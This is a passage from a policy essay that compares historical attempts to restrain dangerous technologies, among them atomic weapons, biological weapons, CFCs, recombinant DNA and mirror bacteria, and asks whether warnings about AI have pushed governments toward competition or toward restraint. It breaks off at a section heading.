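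Some Manhattan Project physicists, including Enrico Fermi and James Franck, called the same year for "efficient international supervision" of nuclear energy, as Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government* recounts. In June 1945 Franck and six colleagues in Chicago wrote what became known as the Franck Report. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island, instead of dropping it on Japan without warning. They argued that nobody would trust a country that used such a weapon by surprise and then proposed to ban it. They suggested controlling the weapon afterwards by rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound of it. A panel of senior scientists, which included Fermi, replied that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

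Nobody can know how Stalin would have responded to an early approach. But Bohr made his proposal before either side had a bomb to give up, an advantage that no later proposal had.

### What each plan would have required

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made radical proposals respectable in Washington. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, suggested that countries first share basic science, then admit United Nations inspectors, and that the United States finally convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a version of this plan. Byrnes had been a hawk, and Zaidi and Dafoe say he changed his position after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. So a smaller advantage from winning the race did more to change his policy than a greater fear of catastrophe. In December Stalin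 agreed to set up a UN commission on atomic energy.

The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from consultants to a committee under Dean Acheson, of the State Department, and David Lilienthal. The consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity with a military use. Inspectors would not have to guess what a government intended, because a government running any such activity itself would be in violation. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain too much if the scheme collapsed. It would supply civilian power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, though this later proved technically impossible.

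Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he made important changes to it. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days after Baruch presented the proposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko plan, 19 June 1946 |
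|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic industry** | An international authority owns all mines and runs all dangerous work | The authority runs dangerous work, but private companies mine and refine | States keep their industries but promise not to make or use bombs |
| **American bombs** | The United States hands them over in stages, with no date for ending production | The United States gives them up in stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
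| **Checking** | The authority licenses and inspects civilian plants | Much the same | A committee under the Security Council |
| **Punishment** | The scheme relies on openness and early warning | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto remains |

### Where the plans collided

The worst disagreement was over whether a ban or controls should come first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the Americans wanted working controls before they gave up any bombs, while the Soviets wanted a ban before serious negotiations began. Each side's order would have left the other exposed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed within months, without a reliable way to learn whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have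 revealed its uranium supplies while the United States went on making bombs.

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn early and lost little.

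Dividing the bargain into small steps, which is supposed to make trust easier, would have helped less here because only the United States could undo its concessions. It could rebuild bombs it had given up, but the Soviet Union could not take back secrets it had revealed.

Much of the public argument was about the Security Council veto, which probably mattered far less than the attention suggested. Baruch insisted that no great power should be able to veto punishment for breaking the treaty. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann saw that removing the veto would make little difference, since the only real sanction against a great power was war. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

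The Soviet Union did change its stated position on inspection. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any checking. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Holloway doesn't take this as proof that Stalin wanted an agreement, since a coherent counter-proposal also helped to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly.

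Zaidi and Dafoe think the Americans were not bargaining in earnest either, because by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. On 31 December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then blocked the proposals with its veto in the Security Council. Shils, in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, records that it also refused the majority's second report, in September 1947.

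### What Truman and Stalin believed

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe find no sign that Stalin feared either the bomb's effects or an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or make up the difference with larger conventional forces, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin well understood Truman would not give up his.

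Truman's position is harder to interpret. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that perhaps no other twentieth-century president opposed nuclear weapons as strongly as Truman did, but that politics at home and abroad limited what he could do about them. Yet Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and left his successor hundreds of atomic weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* quotes his last State of the Union address, in which he warned Stalin that war could now bring only ruin to his regime and his homeland. By then Truman plainly understood the danger, and he had presided over much of the build-up.

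Many American officials knew the bomb was terrible but did not expect an arms race to hurt the United States soon. Few looked more than about a decade ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets' uranium ore was too poor for them to build a bomb quickly and compared Soviet industry with an oxcart. People in Washington joked that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make the suitcase. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence analysts and military planners.

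Some people who took the danger more seriously wanted war. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot called for the United States to issue an ultimatum that it would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that overconfidence about the American lead may have reduced support for such proposals. If so, this overconfidence weakened the case for international control but also made a preventive attack less likely.

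### Three explanations for the failure

Sears thought the plans failed because leaders came to see the bomb as a matter of national security instead of a threat to humanity. His account fits events in Washington fairly well. In early 1946 the State Department had a serious plan to give up the American monopoly. Then news broke of a Soviet spy ring, and relations worsened over Iran and eastern Europe. Meanwhile, the scientists were fighting in Congress over whether civilians or soldiers should run atomic energy at home, which left them less time for the international question and made it more partisan. Oppenheimer lost much of his influence after telling Truman that he had blood on his own hands.

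It is less helpful on Moscow, where Stalin largely decided atomic policy himself. Neither side's public language reveals which description it believed. Both Baruch and Gromyko spoke for humanity while presenting plans that protected their own countries first. Baruch opened with "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005), and Gromyko wanted violations treated as crimes against humanity.

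*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall, 2026) builds on Sears but puts more weight on timing. Rendall argues that people in the 1940s disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity at all. Truman only half believed it, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the threat, armed forces and alliances had come to depend on nuclear weapons. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when nobody is sure what harm it will do, and hardest once everyone knows. Rabitz's theory of regulation that comes too early and then too late is similar.

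Early doubts that atomic weapons could cause human extinction were reasonable. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, there were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, which could have destroyed cities but not humanity. To accept the extinction argument, people had to imagine arsenals that did not yet exist. Bohr and Franck did imagine them, but they did not make the decisions about atomic weapons.

Realists and scholars of verification can explain the failure whatever anyone believed about the danger to humanity. The Soviet Union would not leave its main rival with the only atomic bombs. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and was relying on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, so it refused to give the bomb up without adequate controls, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. Stalin could not accept such controls, because inspectors who found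 his atomic plants would also have found targets for a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. They conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough to produce it.

Zaidi and Dafoe list some very different histories in which international control might have worked. Stalin might have died in 1945 and left more accommodating successors. The United States and the Soviet Union might have been equal in both atomic and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Or policymakers might have been radically more worried about an arms race, so persuasion could have mattered. But Zaidi and Dafoe treat all of these as distant possibilities.

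Stalin's determination to build a bomb is the simplest explanation, since it could have defeated any of the plans. It doesn't explain why the American offer became harsher between March and June, which Sears's attention to domestic politics helps more to explain. Because nobody persuaded Stalin, the case is only weak evidence against the view that governments must be persuaded of catastrophic risk before they regulate. But it suggests that persuasion would have to reach every leader able to block an agreement, since scientists won over much of the public and some senior American officials, and Stalin could still block one.

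### Fallout, Cuba and the test ban of 1963

The first important limit on nuclear weapons came from the danger of radioactive fallout, which people could measure in their own children. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. In the following years, scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Fallout harmed the countries that tested as well as their enemies, even in peacetime.

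The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended their tests in 1958 and began negotiating a permanent ban. They could not agree about underground tests, because instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviets were offering no more than three.

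A ban on tests above ground did not need inspectors. The United States and Britain offered one in September 1961, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, and again in August 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused both times. The Cuban missile crisis followed two months later. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted much the same offer, and the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

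The means of checking compliance had barely changed between the refusal and the agreement, so this is some of the best evidence in nuclear history that fear can help produce a treaty. It isn't conclusive, because the Soviet Union had finished a large series of tests by the end of 1962, and its quarrel with China had become open, which gave Khrushchev another reason to improve relations with Washington.

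Verification still determined what the treaty covered, and the three governments banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. The United States then carried out more tests underground than it had conducted in total before the treaty. Public alarm faded as the fallout declined. Campaigners had persuaded people that testing was poisoning them, which gave governments a reason to move tests underground but not to stop designing new weapons.

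### Satellites, parity and the limits of 1972

Better information about a rival doesn't by itself slow an arms race. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960, the year John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only about 10 to 25 long-range missiles on launchers, fewer than the United States had. The Kennedy administration still went ahead with plans that eventually gave the country about a thousand long-range missiles.

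The United States and the Soviet Union did later agree to some limits. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two missile-defence sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side used its own satellites and other sensors to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other side's.

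A missile freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviets far behind, which gave them a reason to refuse it besides the inspection problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. By 1972 they had about 1,600 launchers for land-based long-range missiles, against 1,054 American ones, while the United States was ahead in bombers and warheads, so neither side had to accept clear inferiority. Since parity and easier checking arrived at about the same time, we can't tell from the missile talks which mattered more. The failure of later talks on anti-satellite weapons, when the superpowers were still roughly equal, suggests that parity was not enough on its own.

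The Cuban missile crisis contributed to nuclear parity. After Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do that to his country again. The Soviet Union then greatly enlarged its missile force. The fear the crisis caused probably both made the test ban easier to reach and strengthened the Soviet case for more weapons.

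Belfield suggested adding the limits on missile defences to Sears's list. Fear of nuclear war was certainly one motive for those limits, but another was the wish to avoid an expensive and pointless competition, which had also led to the naval treaties between the world wars. Defences were expensive and might not work, and each side could overwhelm the other's by building more missiles. In 1969 an American plan for a missile defence system survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie.

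### Why the arsenals kept growing

The 1972 freeze limited the number of launchers but not warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union were both learning to put several warheads on one missile, and the American Minuteman III carried three, so each country could obey the agreement and still multiply the number of targets it could destroy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote in its foreword to a study of *The Baruch Plan* that the future of the world might well depend on the next round of talks. The two sides signed a second agreement in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it. The world's stockpile of warheads had passed 10,000 by 1959 and reached about 70,000 in 1986.

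Many people who thought nuclear war would be a catastrophe also thought nuclear weapons prevented it. For them, more fear of war was a reason to keep the weapons. Rendall takes this belief seriously, but describes deterrence as making major wars rarer and the one that finally comes far worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year. A president who serves four years faces about a 4 percent chance of war, and may reasonably prefer that to the risks of disarming. Over a century, the chance is about 63 percent. Each generation gets most of the benefit of deterrence and leaves much of the expected harm to other countries and to people not yet born, so each may find the risk worth taking until war comes.

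Rendall doubts that most citizens reason so coldly. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war might well kill them, but few have named it among their country's biggest problems. The sociologist Howard Schuman and colleagues found in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about. The public feared fallout differently, because it was already in the milk and governments could plainly stop it.

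ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* credits the SALT agreements with preparing the way for later reductions. The agreements may have helped, but the largest cuts came after the Cold War ended, and the world now has about 12,000 nuclear weapons. This timing supports the rivalry view, since governments gave up most of their warheads only when they had less reason to fear each other. The evidence is mixed, though, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who did as much as anyone to end the rivalry, had come to see nuclear weapons as a threat to all humanity.

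## How biological weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals were restricted

Eight days after the SALT talks with the Soviet Union opened in November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would stop making biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Historians know a good deal about what his advisers thought before he decided, so this case is a better test of the competing theories than most.

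### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Nixon said publicly that biological weapons might cause global epidemics and harm future generations, and that mankind already held too many of "the seeds of its own destruction". He was blunter in private. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that America would never use germs, and that it would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used them on America.

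The record contains three main reasons for the decision:

- Limited military use. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. Officials thought nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack.
- Proliferation. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger from Harvard, argued that American research was pioneering a cheap weapon of mass killing that poorer countries could copy.
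- Public opinion. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas. Critics at home and abroad were also attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them, so the claim that they had limited military use is open to question. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that Nixon was trying to mislead other countries into thinking such weapons were not worth the effort. If so, his government's public statements are poor evidence of how useful it thought the weapons were. Nixon's private remark to Safire is better evidence, because he had no foreign audience to mislead.

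Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons also suggests that military value mattered. He promised only that the United States would not use lethal gas first, and he kept a stockpile for retaliation.

American leaders worried about proliferation because it threatened American security, so they did not need to believe that germs threatened humanity to want restrictions. A country with a large nuclear arsenal had a selfish reason to keep cheap weapons of mass killing rare. Sears expected leaders who thought in terms of national security to compete, but in this case such thinking favoured restraint.

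### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical weapons in the same treaty, but dropped this condition in 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but allows defensive research. It has no inspectors, but a government that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

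Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, explains why governments accepted such a weak treaty on biological weapons. Some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons, so they did not much mind if a rival cheated. The later Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, because governments thought gas was more useful on the battlefield. The lack of concern about cheating on biological weapons would also explain how states reached an agreement, without inspection, in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where inspection has to be intrusive and reveals too much.

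The Soviet Union was soon violating the treaty. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that concealed much of a weapons programme far larger than the one Nixon had closed. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Americans suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, provided firm evidence of the wider programme after he defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

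Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was lying about having ended its biological weapons programme. The United States really had ended it, but this failed to convince the people it was supposed to encourage to do the same. Inspections might have helped, but in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added them to the convention. It said that the proposed visits would not catch cheats and would expose its biological defences and companies' secrets.

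### Two readings of the convention

*Nathan Sears* lists biological weapons among the threats on which the great powers agreed. Two of Sears's three conditions fit the case quite well. The balance of power was becoming steadier as the Soviet Union approached nuclear parity, and scientists who opposed the weapons had access to the White House. His third condition, what leaders believed, fits less well. Nixon's private reasons were mostly military, and the Soviet leadership set out to mass-produce smallpox, which it would have been unlikely to do if it thought germs endangered all humanity.

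Trager thinks the convention succeeded because it required powerful states to give up little, and that such states rarely accept arms control that would reduce their own power. This explanation fits the United States, and it isn't circular, because officials recorded their doubts about the weapons before Nixon acted. It doesn't fit the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons and knew the same biology, but spent heavily for two decades on germ weapons that the United States thought were nearly worthless. A weapon's value evidently depends on what officials believe about it, and perhaps on which officials influence the leader.

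Even so, Trager thinks the convention has probably made biological weapons much less important in world affairs, though nobody can be sure what states would have built without it. He points out that only Syria has recently claimed to have such weapons, and that scientists cannot openly admit to working on them.

### Ozone: what governments knew and when

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which neither burn nor poison people, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

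| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| 22 March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, which promises research and cooperation but sets no limits |
| 16 May 1985 | British scientists report that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station has fallen by more than a third |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which requires industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about 1999 |
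| March 1988 | An international panel of scientists concludes that CFCs are the main cause of the Antarctic loss |
| June 1990 | Governments meeting in London agree to phase out CFCs by 2000 |

Governments signed the Vienna Convention eight weeks before scientists reported the ozone hole, so it cannot have been a response to the hole. They signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after that report, but six months before a scientific panel settled the cause. In 1987 some scientists still thought that changing air currents or solar activity might explain the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their calculations because nobody could yet explain it. The hole probably still increased public pressure on them.

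Governments accepted binding cuts in CFCs when official forecasts of worldwide ozone loss were uncertain and had fallen. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected continued use of CFCs to destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer in the long run, but by 1984 it expected only 2 to 4 percent.

But the protocol is only a partial example of governments acting before the evidence was in. They had known about the proposed mechanism for 13 years, and laboratory work supported it. They agreed only to halve their use of CFCs before scientists settled the cause of the ozone hole, and agreed to end it afterwards. DuPont, the largest producer, told US senators in early March 1988 that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts, but within days of the panel's report it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

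Officials feared that ozone loss would cause cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 1987 that uncontrolled use of CFCs would eventually kill more than 3 million Americans born before 2075. That is a catastrophic risk, but few people involved thought it threatened human survival. The ozone treaties are therefore good evidence that governments can restrict a valuable technology without believing that it might end humanity. Because officials did believe that CFCs could cause great harm, the treaties don't show whether governments would act without that belief.

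### Why cutting CFCs was worth it

The EPA also compared costs and benefits over the period to 2165. In 1985 dollars, it found:

| American choice | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cut CFCs alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |
| Cut CFCs with the other parties to the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths, many of them among people not yet born, so the totals depend heavily on how the agency valued those lives. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, the benefits of acting alone would still have been more than six times the cost. White House economists had reached a similar conclusion before the protocol was signed. In this case the United States was better off holding back whatever other countries did, and Tegmark believes the same would be true with artificial general intelligence.

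Other governments were less keen, because Britain and France had large CFC producers to protect and poorer countries wanted cheap refrigerators. Parties to the protocol therefore agreed to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later to stop importing some products that contained CFCs. The economist Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, has argued that these trade measures turned the problem into one of coordination, because once enough countries had joined, the rest lost more by staying out than by joining. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for it.

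Substitutes mattered too, but their development depended partly on regulation. DuPont had cut back its search for them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if rules created a market for them. Commercial rivalry also helped the treaty. American companies expected Washington to regulate them anyway, and they came to support an international limit because they did not want European competitors to escape the same rules.

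Countries report their own production and trade, but anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after China tightened enforcement. The illegal production had gone on for years, but it gave China no power over other countries, and they had time to respond.

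### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, drug resistance or tumour viruses might escape and infect people. They had no evidence that this would happen. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

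About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more hazardous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared infections did not appear.

The scientists acted before governments did, but they gave up only a few months of work, in a small field where most people knew what their rivals were doing. They also kept biological warfare off the meeting's agenda. Soviet scientists attended, while Biopreparat was beginning to use the same techniques to make weapons.

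### Mirror-image bacteria

A more recent warning concerns hypothetical organisms called mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, known as left- and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail.

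Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) describes a December 2024 warning by 38 researchers that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked. Some of the researchers had hoped to make a mirror cell themselves. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimates that the first mirror organism is 10 to 30 years away.

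The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, contrasts mirror bacteria with early nuclear technology. States were already using nuclear technology when experts warned of the danger, and nuclear weapons brought a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria appear to offer little benefit. Mirror-image proteins may make longer-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce the proteins without a living cell.

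The response to mirror life has been quick by the standards of arms control. A 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar produced a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, though one biosecurity expert was disappointed that none followed immediately. The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

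In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It did so in a footnote to a policy on gain-of-function research, which makes germs more dangerous in order to study them. Officials could therefore address a new risk with little extra effort by extending a rule written mainly for a familiar one. The ban does not cover privately funded work, which would take further legal action to restrict. Institutions that receive federal funds must report such work, and others are only "strongly encouraged" to supervise it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that American microbiologists object to the policy as a whole because they think its broad categories will hamper research on infectious disease.

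It isn't certain that every scientist has given up the goal of creating mirror life. An article in Think Global Health said its authors knew of no scientist who still had that long-term goal. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. The Chinese biologist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, argues that a ban would be premature and, according to *Mirror Life*, compares it to banning alternating current before electrification. He objects mainly to losing the useful research that would be done along the way.

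Kalra and colleagues want the United States to commit to not building mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying to. This makes sense if nobody could control the organism, since an American mirror bacterium would be no defence against a foreign one. They name three beliefs that might lead somebody to build it anyway: that the scientists are wrong, that the risks are controllable, or that the organism would make a usable weapon. All three are wrong if the warning is right, so persuasion can help more here than it could if the builder stood to gain.

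Defensive research could also create pressure to build a mirror organism. Experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 noted that many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life was created, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. An official preparing for a foreign mirror organism might therefore want a sample. Publicity can also be dangerous. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, a leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

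Kalra and colleagues think lasting prevention requires working openly with China. The July policy may make that harder because it bars federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", and the presidential order behind it gives China as an example.

So far this is encouraging evidence that early warning can work. Scientists abandoned a project because they came to believe it was dangerous, before any accident and without inspectors. But they gave up very little, and restraint will be harder when the organism is easier to make. BBC Science Focus quotes the UN board's concern that falling costs could allow a wider range of people to try making it.

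### The cases side by side

| Case | Seen as catastrophic? | Value to the holder | Number of actors | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons, 1946 | By many scientists and some American officials, but not by Stalin | Very high | Two that mattered | The two sides could not agree on it | Arms race |
| Biological weapons, United States, 1969 | In Nixon's speech, but less so in private | Low, for a nuclear power | One | None | Programme ended |
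| Biological weapons, Soviet Union, 1972 | Little sign of it | High, judging by what it spent | Two superpowers, then most states | None | Treaty signed and secretly violated |
| CFCs, 1987 | As a threat to millions of lives, though not to human survival | Commercial, with substitutes in prospect | A few large producers and many users | Countries' own reports and measurements of the air | CFC production almost ended |
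| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | As a possible source of epidemics | High for science, but a short pause cost little | A small number of laboratories | Openness among colleagues | Pause, then safety rules |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | By many of the scientists involved | Apparently low | Few now, perhaps many later | None yet | No organism so far |

This table is not a sound basis for calculating odds. Scholars write much more about alarming technologies and signed treaties than about weapons that armies quietly dropped. Around 1950, for example, the United States tested weapons that scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, then lost interest without any treaty. Slow failures are also easy to leave out. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for ordinary cars stopped in 2021. The table also could not include a race that ended in human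 extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

The ozone treaties are the most successful case and also the hardest to apply to a contest for power. A country that gave up CFCs had to buy different refrigerators, but a rival that kept using CFCs gained no military advantage over it. DuPont could also sell a substitute that cooled food just as well. If a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance gave it up, a rival might still get it.

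## Have warnings about AI produced competition or restraint?

Governments have heard for years that advanced AI could make one country dominant and that it could kill everyone. Some people who believe the second message worry that campaigns about extinction backfire because officials take in only the first. On this view, an official who hears that AI may one day outthink all of humanity may decide that their own country should have such a powerful technology first. The claim that its owner could not control it is subtler and easier to doubt.

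Something like this did happen among companies. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning about superintelligence, and Altman thought the warnings had interested many people in AGI and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. A month later Elon Musk signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and by July he had announced his own AI company. Altman and Musk both thought AI was dangerous and concluded that they should help build it, which is the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium.

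It is hard to tell whether warnings about AI have pushed governments to compete. Many officials talk about AI's power and never mention loss of control, but they could have got the idea that AI is powerful as easily from companies selling it as from people warning about it. When Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, hardly anyone in Washington had heard of an atomic bomb, so his letter was news. By 2024, some of the world's largest companies were openly spending huge sums on AI, so a campaigner who told an official that the technology was powerful added very little.

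### What Washington heard

The clearest official call for a race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Rendall and colleagues quote its recommendation of "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which the commission described as a system that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI companies and priority access to supplies. It did not mention in its recommendation that such a system might escape its makers' control.

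This is the best documentary evidence for the backfire claim, because the commission accepted the most dramatic forecasts of AI's power but left out the danger. But Congress created the commission to study threats from China, so it would probably have seen AI as a contest anyway. In his essay, published five months earlier, Aschenbrenner had both warned about superintelligence and urged America to win. If the commission got the idea from him, it was repeating his advice rather than misunderstanding a warning.

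Some officials warned about both catastrophe and losing to China. In January 2025 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's outgoing national security adviser, told Axios that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. Anyone who accepted both warnings had reason to be careful but also to hurry.

The next administration mostly dismissed the warnings. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". That July the White House published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, which opened by describing a race for global dominance in AI and set out to remove regulations that might slow American companies. The plan also recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, and tests of advanced models for national-security risks, but it did not treat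 loss of control as a reason to slow down. Vance and the plan's drafters had heard the warnings and thought they were exaggerated, so the warnings failed to persuade them rather than backfiring.

Rivals' achievements seem to have done more than warnings of extinction to make governments compete. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. China had a similar shock in 2016 and 2017, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best players of Go, a game that people in China have played for thousands of years. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

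By September 2026 Trump preferred to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said that China had agreed to use the term too, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. People who fear superintelligence had used the word for a machine that nobody yet knows how to control, but Trump uses it for all AI, including products already on sale. The term has spread without the fear, as the backfire claim would predict, though nobody has shown that the term made the administration race harder. Trump's usage also makes official statements hard to interpret, because a government that promises to manage the risks of "SI" may only have chatbots and drones in mind.

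### Is there a race to superintelligence?

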